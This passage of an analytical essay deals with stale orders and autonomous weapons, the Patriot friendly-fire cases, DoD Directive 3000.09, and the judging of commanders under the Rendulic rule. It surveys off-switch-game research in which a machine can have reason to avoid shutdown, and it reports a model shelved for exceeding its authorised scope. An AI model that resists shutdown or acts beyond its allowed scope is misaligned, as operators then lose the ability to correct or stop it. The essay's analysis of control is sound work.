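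For most armed machines that attack, the best default is to suspend any action they cannot undo and continue the rest. A drone that has lost its link can hold its fire and still watch the road. Preferring reversible choices also helps a soldier with an unclear order, but in both cases the opportunity to act may pass.

The right response also depends on what has gone wrong. If an instruction is ambiguous, the machine should request clarification from the person who wrote it, who can usually provide it. If the task is outdated because the bridge has collapsed, a camera can show this, and the machine should report it and wait for new work. If the intent is outdated because nobody wants the attack any more, the machine will probably detect nothing unusual, since the target is still in place and the route is still clear.

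Designers can reduce this last danger by making permission to use force expire unless a person renews it. As with a time limit on an order, an enemy can exploit this by jamming the renewals. That risk may be acceptable for a drone hunting artillery, since the army loses only a chance to attack. It is not worth taking for a system protecting a hospital from missiles, so the two systems should have different defaults.

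### How much asking is worth

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2017) analyses the value of a robot asking a person before it acts. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose an action and wait while the person decides whether to switch the robot off. It aims to do what the person wants but is uncertain what that is.

Let U be the value of the action to the person. Acting at once is worth E[U], the average of U, and switching off is worth 0. A person who always judges correctly allows the action when U is positive and prevents it when U is negative, so waiting for her is worth E[max(U, 0)]. This is never less than the value of acting or of switching off, and it is greater than both if the action might be either good or bad. The robot's uncertainty about what the person wants therefore gives it a reason to leave its off switch alone.

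Suppose an armed drone finds a vehicle that is probably the missile launcher it is looking for. Hitting the launcher is worth +10, and the chance that the vehicle is the launcher is 0.6. Otherwise it is a civilian lorry, and hitting it is worth −20. These values are invented. Firing is worth

0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2.

Holding fire is worth 0. Asking a perfectly informed person is worth 0.6 × 10, or 6, because she approves the attack only if the vehicle is the launcher.

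Real supervisors make mistakes. If she judges correctly with probability a, whichever vehicle it is, asking is worth

6a − 8(1 − a) = 14a − 8.

Asking beats holding fire only when a, the probability that the supervisor is right, is greater than 8/14, or about 0.57. A supervisor whose information is out of date may fall below that. Suppose she is right 95% of the time with fresh information, and her advantage over a coin toss halves every 20 minutes. After 40 minutes she is right about 61% of the time, and asking is still slightly better than holding fire. After an hour she is right about 56% of the time, and the drone would do better to hold fire.

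A single accuracy figure can also mislead, because it matters which mistakes she makes.

| Supervisor | Approves a good attack | Approves a bad attack | Value of asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfectly informed | 100% | 0% | 6 |
| Right nine times in ten | 90% | 10% | 4.6 |
| Approves everything | 100% | 100% | −2 |
| Refuses everything | 0% | 0% | 0 |

The supervisor who approves everything is right 60% of the time, which is above the threshold, but asking her is no better than firing without asking. A supervisor whose old map shows a missile launcher at that spot may also approve every request to fire there.

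The drone's question should therefore include the information she needs to correct her understanding of the situation. A new image, the time it was taken and the fact that the vehicle has civilian markings would give her a chance to notice the problem. If the drone sends only "Request permission to attack target 4", she may consult the old map.

### Replies to the off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues recognised that the robot's incentive to wait weakens when the person makes mistakes. It can disappear if the robot is also confident. If the drone's software estimates a 95% chance that the vehicle is the launcher, it would value firing at 8.5 and asking a supervisor who is right nine times in ten at 8.45, so it would choose to fire without asking. But if the true chance is 60%, firing is worth −2 and asking is worth 4.6.

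Ryan Carey criticised the approach on similar grounds in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2018). In his examples, programmers make an error in setting the range of goals a machine considers possible, and the machine loses its incentive to follow a shutdown command because the command no longer gives it useful information about what people want. Carey argued for systems that would obey such commands under weaker assumptions, for example that one small module works correctly and engineers have verified it. For a weapon, this would mean a ceasefire command that cuts off the firing circuit whatever the targeting software calculates.

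Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) dropped a different assumption in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, where the person and the machine have different information. They proved that even a machine assisting a perfectly rational person can sometimes get the best expected result by avoiding shutdown. Letting the two communicate never lowers their best expected result, but limited communication can make the machine defer less often.

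This result fits a cut-off battlefield better than the original game does, but it is a poor reason to let a weapon ignore its operator. The best policy in the model depends on the machine having the right goal and an accurate idea of what the person can see, and engineers can rarely confirm either in advance. If a machine ignores a command to cease fire, nobody can tell at the time whether it has better information or faulty software. An army that wants to keep control of its weapons has to accept that they will sometimes stop when they should have continued.

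### Whether a machine should obey a mistaken order

Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) compared two kinds of robot in *Should Robots Be Obedient?* A person with fixed preferences gives each robot a series of orders and sometimes makes a mistake. The obedient robot carries out every order literally. The other uses all her orders so far to estimate what she wants, and acts on that estimate even when this means disobeying her latest order.

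With a correct model of the person, the estimating robot can do better than an obedient one because it can filter out her occasional errors. But when the researchers left things she cared about out of the model, the robot could do worse than one that simply obeyed. Adding irrelevant features did less damage. The researchers suggested that robots should err towards obedience, and proposed checking for a faulty model by having the robot follow orders at first and record how often it would have disobeyed. If it would have disobeyed often, its model probably leaves something out.

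A drone that estimated the commander's wishes from B Company's form would have lacked the same information about the barn, and would have had more freedom to act on its mistake.

The study did not address outdated intent, because the person's preferences stay fixed throughout. A drone that has lost contact with its commander has only orders from before the facts changed. If it treats each one as evidence of what she wants now, a long history makes it more confident that she still wants what she wanted then. Software that estimates intent should therefore give old orders less weight as conditions change, and ask for clarification when its estimate depends mainly on old orders.

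Holding fire against orders is usually easier to put right than firing against them. A sensible rule for attack weapons would let software block an engagement, for example when it detects a child beside the target, but never start one that a person has forbidden. The rule suits air defence less well, because holding fire on an incoming missile can let it kill everyone near its target.

Unarmed machines can have more freedom. The drone over the village could leave the hatch to follow five people to a barn without much risk, even though its form put the hatch first. If leaving was a mistake, the drone would lose a minute of watching the hatch. Designers could let such machines depart from their task list briefly, provided they report it and stay within their area.

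### The Patriot shootings of 2003

Patriot is an American air-defence system that tracks and classifies aircraft and missiles. It can fire automatically or only with its crew's approval. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three airmen.

On 23 March a battery destroyed a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. According to the British Ministry of Defence's 2004 accident summary, the software had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar transmitters. The classification criteria were broader than the threat from Iraq required. The equipment that should have identified the Tornado as friendly had probably failed. The battery also lacked its own communications equipment, so its crew did not have the wider picture of the airspace.

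The crew had about a minute to decide, and they approved the launch. They had trained to react quickly and to trust the system. The inquiry concluded that if they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. Holding fire would have saved the two airmen, but it might have led to the Patriot crew's deaths if the track had been a real missile.

On 2 April a Patriot shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. Paul Scharre, who led the working group that drafted the Pentagon's 2012 policy on autonomous weapons, describes the incident in *Army of None* (2018). A battery was tracking what appeared to be a ballistic missile, but no missile existed. Crews had kept their launchers on standby as a precaution since the loss of the Tornado, and an officer ordered the launchers made ready. She had not ordered anyone to fire,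 but the system was in automatic mode, so readying the launchers allowed it to engage.

A person would have clearly understood the officer's order to mean prepare to fire and wait. But because the machine was set to automatic, the order had the effect of an order to shoot. Keeping the launchers on standby as a precaution had also hidden the automatic setting, which did nothing until somebody lifted the standby.

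In 2005 a task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, found that the system operated largely automatically, a design suited to heavy missile attacks. That design was badly matched to this war, in which coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties and the batteries engaged nine ballistic missiles. As a hypothetical example, if every sortie had passed a battery and the software had mistaken one in 5,000 for a missile, it would have produced about eight false alarms, nearly as many as there were real missiles.

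The Tornado case also shows the danger of relying on a person's approval alone. A crew that has one minute to decide, has no independent information and is trained to trust the classification will approve almost everything. In the drone example, asking such a crew is no better than firing without asking.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The main American policy is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09. It classes a weapon as autonomous if, after someone has switched it on, it can choose its own targets and attack them with no more input from an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon may engage only the targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected.

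Designers must build both kinds of weapon to complete engagements within limits on time, area and other factors that match what the commander and operator intend. If a weapon cannot do this, it must "terminate the engagement or obtain additional operator input before continuing the engagement".

The directive also uses commander's intent to define an unintended engagement as the use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not mean to target. This includes civilian harm beyond what the law of war, the rules of engagement and the commander's intent allow. The Department wants to reduce unintended engagements to acceptable levels while still meeting the mission's objectives, so its goal is not a weapon that never fires.

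The requirement to stop or ask works best for limits that a weapon can measure. If a weapon is authorized to operate in one area for an hour, its clock and navigation equipment can detect when it has passed either limit, but not that a ceasefire began ten minutes into the hour. The requirement therefore deals with outdated intent only if somebody has translated the commander's purpose into a measurable limit, or is watching and can intervene.

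In an example from Just Security, a brigade launches a swarm of drones at a particular formation of tanks that reconnaissance spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered to find cover. According to the article, it is uncertain whether the drones may now search the area for individual tanks that supposedly belonged to the formation.

Under the directive's definitions, the swarm probably should not attack other tanks of the same type once the formation has scattered. A particular formation counts as a specific target group, but a type of tank does not. If the swarm starts looking for any tank of the right type, it is choosing targets that no operator selected, which makes it an autonomous weapon mid-flight. The commander may also have wanted to break up the formation before it attacked, which the scattering may already have achieved. The swarm should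 therefore hold and ask for instructions, or leave.

The previous edition of the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2012) barred semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned platforms from selecting new targets if communications failed. The matching paragraph of the 2023 edition omits this rule, although semi-autonomous weapons must still keep to targets that an operator selected. The older wording was more direct because it specified the situation designers had to plan for.

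The directive does not cover much of the software that handles intent. It excludes cyber capabilities, autonomous systems that are not weapons, and unarmed platforms such as B Company's drone, whose report could determine whether the barn is blown up. It probably also excludes software that recommends targets to a commander, depending on how closely that software is tied to a weapon.

Officials sometimes describe the policy as stricter than it is. In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a defence official said that, under the directive, a human operator has always been "in the loop" when the military uses autonomous capabilities. The text has a looser requirement, "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Human Rights Watch (2023) noted that the 2023 edition kept the older definition of an autonomous weapon as one that needs no further intervention.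 A commander could exercise judgement when she launches such a weapon but have no part in its choice of target an hour later, even if the order has gone out of date by then.

### The 2026 update and targeting doctrine

President Trump's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued on 5 June, ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year. In mid-August the Department of War's *DoW Issuances*, the official list of directives, still showed the January 2023 text. (The Department of Defense has used "Department of War" as a second name since September 2025, as the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* explains.) It is unclear whether the Pentagon issued the update after that, so the stop-or-ask rule may have changed.

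The memorandum defines two properties the White House wants in military AI. "Controllability" is the ability to monitor a system's operation and results and take corrective action. "Steerability" is the ability to shape its internal behaviour to pursue given objectives. A highly steerable machine could still be dangerous when its objectives lapse, because it would keep pursuing them. Controllability helps in that case, but only if a person is watching and has a working link to the machine.

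The memorandum also requires agencies to ensure that no company or adversary can disable, degrade or secretly change an AI system that American forces rely on. This protects commanders from a supplier who objects to an operation. But a supplier who discovers a dangerous fault also cannot shut the system down without the government, so the military needs its own way to act quickly on a supplier's warning.

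A week after the memorandum, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth that a rushed update could increase the risk of friendly fire and civilian harm. He asked how the new version would prevent both, including harm from software that recommends targets. He also warned that adversaries might manipulate hastily fielded weapons to cause an incident and turn host countries against American bases. An enemy who knew a weapon's default response could exploit it similarly, for instance by jamming a system that continues its attack when it loses contact.

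NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* reports that the American targeting doctrine approved in April 2026 envisages a shift from current practice, in which humans initiate actions, to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". The doctrine states that the speed of future warfare may require completely autonomous systems. It also states that relying on AI alone raises serious moral and legal dilemmas that need clear ethical guidelines, but it does not supply them. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg, whose report NDTV carried, that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions.

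Under human monitoring, the machine proceeds unless someone objects. Silence means consent only if the supervisor received the machine's message, just as when a subordinate announces what she will do unless forbidden. The machine should therefore treat a missing acknowledgement as a reason to hold. Otherwise, jamming would turn a supervised weapon into an unsupervised one without anyone changing a setting.

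International talks have produced little that binds states. In 2023 a UN group of government experts agreed that states should, where necessary, limit the types of target an autonomous weapon can engage and the duration, area and scale of its operation. Limits on duration would help most with outdated intent, because they cap how long a weapon can act on old instructions. The UN had hoped for a binding treaty by 2026. According to Just Security, states were still discussing draft text in 2025 and had not agreed on how to define these weapons.

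### Testing whether a machine stops

The 2023 directive requires realistic tests against adversaries who adapt, new tests after software changes, and monitoring for changes in the operating environment that would call for more testing. These requirements are useful when orders are out of date, because a weapon that worked in a desert full of tanks may behave differently in a village.

It is harder to tell how well programmes meet such standards. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes an October survey by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. The office questioned officials from ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their projects after deployment, and four said their requirements did not match the Pentagon's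 guidelines for responsible AI. Some of the projects were at an early stage, and the sample is too small to represent them all. But a system that nobody monitors does not meet the White House's definition of controllable.

Commercial developers also have trouble keeping AI systems within set limits. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* says that in September 2026 OpenAI shelved the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

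Testers could measure a machine's response to lapsed intent by running each scenario in two versions, one where the purpose holds throughout and one where it lapses halfway. In the second version, they would vary the notice the machine receives, from a clear message to a garbled one to none. Testers need both versions because a machine that stops in every run would pass the lapsed cases but fail the ordinary ones.

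Testing also requires many runs. If a weapon stops correctly in all 300 independent trials, the testers can be 95% confident only that it fails less than about 1% of the time. For a target list of 1,000 buildings, that could still mean several unwanted attacks. The figure also applies only to situations like those in the tests, and an enemy will look for situations the tests didn't cover.

### The drone loses its link

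At 05:18, a minute after the family runs into the barn, enemy jamming cuts the drone's link to B Company. The form has no entry for this, so the drone follows the manufacturer's default. It flies back towards its operator until the link returns, then sends the pictures it has stored.

The link returns at 05:19. The soldier at the screen skims the last two minutes of pictures and sees five people go through the barn door. He shouts to the company commander, who stops the firing party with about 40 seconds left.

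The default saved the family by accident, because the manufacturer chose it so that customers would lose fewer drones. Holding position over the hatch is just as reasonable a default for a lookout, but with that default the pictures would still have been on board at 05:20. They would also still have been on board if the enemy had not jammed the link, because the drone would have kept watching the hatch.

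B Company would have relied less on luck if the firing party had been ordered to wait until a soldier had confirmed within the last minute that the barn was empty.

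## Judging the decision afterwards

Nobody died in the barn, so an army that investigates only deaths would never examine the decision to blow it up. If the drone's pictures had arrived a minute later, the same decision would have killed a family, and investigators would have asked for every message sent that night. A fair reviewer should reach the same verdict on B Company's commander in both cases, because she would have acted on the same information. The best-known legal authority for judging commanders on the information they had is the trial of a general who devastated a province to slow a pursuit that never came on the scale he feared.

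### The destruction of Finnmark

In 1947 and 1948 an American military tribunal at Nuremberg tried a group of German generals, mostly for killing civilians in occupied Yugoslavia and Greece. The United Nations War Crimes Commission's *The Hostages Trial* (1949) reproduces long passages of the judgment.

One charge against General Lothar Rendulic concerned Norway. He commanded a German army in Finland when Finland made peace with the Soviet Union in September 1944 and gave the Germans fourteen days to leave. Two of his three corps needed three months to fight their way out over about 1,000 kilometres of poor road. In mid-October Germany recalled his four best divisions, roughly halving his strength. Soviet troops could follow him by land or come ashore behind him, and the cold and the short days made air reconnaissance almost impossible.

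As his army withdrew through Finnmark, in the far north of Norway, it removed most of the population and destroyed the houses, bridges, roads and ports. The damage was still visible three years later. The Soviet army did not pursue him as far as he had expected.

The charge against Rendulic depended on whether the destruction fell within the necessity exception in Article 23(g) of the Hague Regulations. The tribunal accepted that, in hindsight, one could well conclude that it had not been necessary. But it held that it had to judge the situation "as it appeared to the defendant at the time". Rendulic could "honestly conclude" from what he knew that the destruction was necessary, so his mistake was not a crime. The tribunal acquitted him on this charge and sentenced him to twenty years for others, according to the Nuremberg Trials Project's *Transcript for NMT 7*. Lawyers now use the name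 "Rendulic rule" for the principle that a commander's decision is judged by the situation as it appeared to him at the time.

### Why necessity did not help List

Rendulic's co-defendant Wilhelm List had too few troops to control the Balkans. The German high command refused to send more and demanded harsher measures against the population. List protested, but he did not stop his forces from killing thousands of people in reprisal for attacks by others. The tribunal sentenced him to life in prison. It held that he had to obey the law "even if it results in the loss of a battle or even a war", and that if lawful measures failed, he could have limited his operations or withdrawn from part of the country.

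The two verdicts are consistent because the rules protecting the inhabitants, unlike Article 23(g), had no exception for necessity. A reviewer should therefore identify the rule before asking what the commander believed. Under rules without that exception, other kinds of mistake can still matter, such as when a soldier shoots a farmer he reasonably took for an enemy.

The tribunal gave generals more discretion than the law does today. It thought customary law allowed an army to shoot hostages as a last resort, but the Fourth Geneva Convention banned hostage-taking the following year.

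The tribunal also considered what Italian officers had known. When Italy signed an armistice with the Allies in September 1943, General Antonio Gandin refused to surrender his division on the Greek island of Cephalonia to the Germans. His own superior had told him to surrender, but Gandin said his orders were unclear. The Germans shot him and his staff for mutiny. The tribunal held that the shootings were a crime, partly because Italy was still Germany's ally as far as its commanders there knew. In this case, judging people by what they knew at the time favored the Italians.

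### What the tribunal failed to ask

The Lieber Institute's *Honest Errors, the Rendulic Rule, and Modern Combat Decision-Making* (2023) summarises research that casts doubt on Rendulic's honesty. Papers from the time show that he thought some destruction was necessary, but not the devastation of the whole region. The idea of devastating it all came from Josef Terboven, the German governor of Norway, who had political reasons for emptying the north before the exiled Norwegian government could return. Hitler approved it on 28 October 1944, and Rendulic passed on the order the next day.

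According to the Nuremberg Trials Project, the prosecutors told the tribunal that the Soviet advance had been rather slow, but they did not ask why Rendulic had not matched the destruction to the danger in each place. The judges mostly took his account at face value and treated his fear of attack as if it had stayed the same throughout. By late November he had growing reason to think that a Soviet invasion from the east was unlikely, although he still had to consider a landing from the sea. Burning a harbour in October and burning an inland farmhouse in December were separate decisions, and each needed its own justification.

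The Rendulic rule can be sound even if Rendulic did not deserve to benefit from it. Without it, a commander who had reasoned well could become a criminal because the enemy changed its plans. The rule also has to apply when events happen to favour the commander. If the Soviet army had attacked, the ruins would have slowed it down, but this would not have shown that Rendulic burned the houses to slow it.

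### The reasonable commander

Courts and lawyers have since added that a commander's mistake must be reasonable as well as honest. In 2003 judges at the Yugoslav tribunal convicted Stanislav Galić, who had commanded the Bosnian Serb forces besieging Sarajevo. To judge whether an attack was excessive, they asked whether a reasonably well-informed person in the attacker's position, "making reasonable use of the information available to him or her", could have expected excessive civilian casualties.

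Criminal courts may be more lenient about carelessness. Under the Rome Statute, a mistake of fact is a defence if it means the accused lacked the state of mind the crime requires, and an honest but careless mistake might qualify. The Lieber Institute article argues that the International Criminal Court should also require the mistake to be reasonable. Without that requirement, a reviewer could properly find that an attack broke the law of war but that nobody committed a crime the court could punish.

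Critics object that judging commanders by what they knew rewards those who know little. Piątkowski (2013), in *The Rendulic Rule and the Law of Aerial Warfare*, describes the Rendulic Rule as applying to commanders who trusted intelligence that later proved irrelevant, outdated or false. If that were the whole test, an officer could protect herself by not checking the intelligence she received.

The air strike near Kunduz in Afghanistan in September 2009 shows why this worries people. *How do you judge tough military decisions?* (Furze, 2019) describes how Taliban fighters stole two fuel trucks, which got stuck on a river bank, and local people came to collect the fuel. An American jet bombed the trucks at the request of German forces, killing up to 142 people, most of them civilians. German federal prosecutors cleared the officers involved because they had not known civilians were there.

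Colonel Georg Klein, who ordered the strike, had made some effort to find out who was at the trucks, and an informant repeatedly assured him that everyone there was an insurgent. But Klein rejected the pilots' suggestion that they first fly low over the crowd, which might have scattered it. The trucks were not moving, so there was time for this, and the case against him therefore rests much more on his refusal than on the number of dead.

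The tribunal in the Hostages Trial held that a commanding general who receives inadequate reports must demand further ones, and that he cannot use his own neglect as a defence if he fails to do so. The duty to verify targets in Additional Protocol I supports the same approach. A reviewer should therefore consider what the commander could have learned in the time available, as well as what she knew.

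This answer works less well when an organisation keeps information from its own people. A drone operator cannot search every database in the chain of command, so he may reasonably believe a false record. The reviewer then has to ask why the record was false and who knew.

Reasonable commanders also disagree. *Unreliable protection* (2020) reports an experiment on proportionality that compared laypeople, military officers and other experts. The officers and experts understood the principle in the abstract but did not reach similar enough judgements about particular cases. A reviewer who asks "Would I have done this?" therefore gets only one person's judgement. A better method is to give several officers the order and the facts known at the time, and ask each what they would do. If three out of ten read the order as the subordinate did, her reading was probably reasonable, even though most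 disagreed.

### How outcomes change the verdict

The officers who review the decision should not know how the operation ended. Outcome bias is the tendency to rate a decision as better or worse because of its result, even when the result is not evidence of the decision's quality. Baron and Hershey (1988) demonstrated this with medical decisions and gambles in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, but their first experiment had only 20 participants.

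Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated part of that experiment with 692 people online. Everyone read about a man with a heart condition who could have an operation. It would relieve his pain and probably lengthen his life, but it kills 8% of patients. Either the man or his doctor decided to go ahead. Half read that the operation succeeded and half that it failed, and they all rated the decision from −3 to 3.

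| Who was judging | Average rating after success | Average rating after failure |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 1.78 | 0.68 |
| Those judging the doctor's decision | 1.81 | 0.45 |
| Those who thought outcomes should not count | 1.71 | 0.96 |

The last row covers only 44 people, so the size of that gap is uncertain, but the gap suggests that telling reviewers to ignore the outcome will not be enough. The experiment used a single medical case, and its participants were not professional investigators.

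Broude and Levy (2019), in *Outcome Bias and Expertise in Investigations under International Humanitarian Law*, tested for outcome bias in judgements of military decisions. They gave participants three invented attacks to judge, one based on Kunduz, and varied whether civilians had died. According to Furze, the participants were Australian officers, students in Melbourne, and Israeli students with and without combat experience. Every group showed some bias, but the Israeli students with combat experience showed the least, and the Australian officers also showed comparatively little. Broude and Levy suggest that people who have made operational decisions may be less prone to the bias than legal experts. This is a reason to put such people on review panels, though officers may also be biased in favour of their colleagues.

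Outcome bias is particularly unfair to officers who show initiative, because departing from an order is a gamble. With the values in the earlier decision model, departing was worthwhile at a 70% chance of being right and a mistake at 30%. Suppose departures are split evenly between these two cases, and an army rewards every success and punishes every failure. Then 30% of the officers it rewards decided badly, and 30% of those it punishes decided well. Nelson won at Copenhagen after ignoring the recall, but the outcome alone doesn't settle whether he was right to ignore it.

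Inbar Levy told Furze about other research in which people took fewer risks when they expected to be judged in hindsight. This effect would add to the fear of punishment that already discourages officers from departing from outdated orders.

Armies could reduce the bias by having reviewers read what the officer knew and write their verdict before learning what happened. Aiyer and colleagues cite a study by Sezer and others in which people showed less outcome bias when they considered the decision-maker's intentions first. The result is hard to hide if armies review only decisions that went wrong, so they should also send reviewers successful departures from orders and near misses.

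Investigators may still use the outcome to decide where to look. If they found a body in the barn, they would know that the barn was not empty, and would then ask who could have seen someone enter.

### Responsibility for a vague or stale order

A reviewer also has to decide how much of the fault belongs to the person who gave the order. Under the U.S. Army's *ADP 6-0* (2019), subordinates have a duty to use initiative, and commanders have a duty to issue an appropriate intent and prepare subordinates to act on it. Higher commanders should identify and reduce risks, including ethical ones, as far as they can before leaving them to subordinates.

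| What went wrong | The commander answers for | The subordinate answers for |
|---|---|---|
| The order had two reasonable meanings | Writing it that way and not checking how she understood it | Not asking, if she saw the problem and had time |
| The commander learned that the facts had changed | Not sending an update he could have sent | Ignoring any signs of the change that she saw herself |
| Only the subordinate could see the change | Not telling her what he needed to hear about | Not reporting it or acting on it |
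| She was out of contact | Giving no time limit or means of recall | Carrying on after clear evidence that the purpose had lapsed |

One officer's fault does not reduce another's responsibility. At Balaclava, Lucan failed to check an unclear order with Raglan, but Raglan was still responsible for its being unclear. Raglan told London that Lucan had misunderstood the order, and the government recalled Lucan and refused him a court martial. The person who wrote an unclear order should not run the inquiry into how someone else read it.

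A vague order that merely sends a company to the wrong hill is a matter for the army, but holding a commander criminally liable requires more. In its 2001 judgment against Dario Kordić and Mario Čerkez, the ICTY, the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, stated that a superior is liable for subordinates' crimes if he knew or had reason to know of them and did not take necessary and reasonable steps to prevent or punish them. The Case Matrix Network, which publishes guides to proving international crimes, lists a failure to issue the necessary orders as possible evidence that a superior did not take those steps.

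The tribunal in the Hostages Trial also held that commanders who were away or busy remained responsible for what followed from their own orders and policies, and had to cancel illegal orders by others if there was time. They were not normally responsible for new decisions that others made in an emergency, unless they approved of those decisions afterwards. Hubert Lanz, a corps commander, said he had been too busy with tactics to deal with reprisal killings. The tribunal called this "a very lame excuse", according to the Nuremberg Trials Project.

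### When a machine acted on the intent

In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias described a "responsibility gap" for machines that learn. He argued that if nobody can predict or control what such a machine does, nobody can fairly be blamed for it. Robert Sparrow applied the argument to autonomous weapons in 2007 and found no satisfactory case for blaming the programmer, the commander or the machine.

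The argument is strongest in criminal law. Command responsibility covers crimes by subordinates, and a machine cannot commit a crime, so prosecutors would usually have to show that a person was guilty because of her own decision to use it. Several people might each have been slightly careless without any of them having a guilty mind. But someone still chose to deploy a machine whose behavior nobody could predict, and a reviewer can ask whether that choice was reasonable. Armies can also discipline people for neglect. Under Additional Protocol I, a state is responsible for what its forces do and may have to pay compensation.

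A 2026 article on The Cove, the Australian Army's professional discussion site, describes a commander who has ninety seconds to decide whether to strike a target. Software supplied by an ally has recommended the target with a confidence of 0.94. She did not build the software and cannot fully audit it, but she answers for the strike under Australian law. The article argues that published Australian doctrine does not yet set the standard for judging her.

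The article suggests that after each such strike the unit should record the model, its confidence score, how people verified the target and any doubts about the training data. Staff would flag a recommendation if the model had recently changed or an ally had supplied the data. The article also suggests that a legal adviser ask the commander what she would check if she had ten more seconds. Her answer would give a later reviewer direct evidence of which gaps in her knowledge she was aware of.

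These records would help explain why the software chose a target, but they omit whether anybody still wanted the attack. A review of stale intent also needs:

- the exact instructions the machine had, who wrote them and who approved them
- when a person last confirmed each assumption
- every later change to the order, including any that never reached the machine
- when the link failed and which default took over
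- what the operator saw, and how long she had to object

With these records, a reviewer can work out who was responsible for each failure. The commander who set the purpose is responsible for leaving it out of date when she could have changed it. Whoever translated it into tasks is responsible for gaps that a reasonable test would have found. The designers are responsible for unsafe defaults, and the officials who accepted the system are responsible for buying one that nobody could stop or audit. If an operator had twenty seconds to decide and no independent information, the reviewer should look first at whoever designed the job that way.

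### Reviewing the bridge

A reviewer could use these six questions to judge the decision to demolish the barn.

| Question | At the bridge |
|---|---|
| What did she know, and how old was it? | The battalion had confirmed at 05:00 that ambulances needed the bridge. Her note that the barn was empty dated from 04:10 |
| What could she have learned in time? | She had ten minutes after the warning in which to have someone watch the barn door |
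| Was her reading of the order reasonable? | Yes. Holding the bridge served the brigade's purpose, and the barn could hide someone coming to blow it up |
| Could she ask? | Yes, by relay, and she did. But the battalion could not have told her who was in the barn |
| Did she check law and necessity? | She had a current reason for the demolition and warned the family in the house, but did not recheck the barn |
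| Who else contributed? | The battalion's form had no entry for unarmed people near a target or for a lost link |

The reviewer should find that she was right to stay at the bridge and had good reason to demolish the barn. But she had just told a family to leave their house and should have expected them to run to the nearest shelter. The battalion shares the fault because nobody had tested its form against such an obvious case.

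If the family had died, the review would be far more painful, and the state might owe their relatives compensation. The finding about her decision should still be that she relied on a check that was seventy minutes old after doing something likely to make it wrong.
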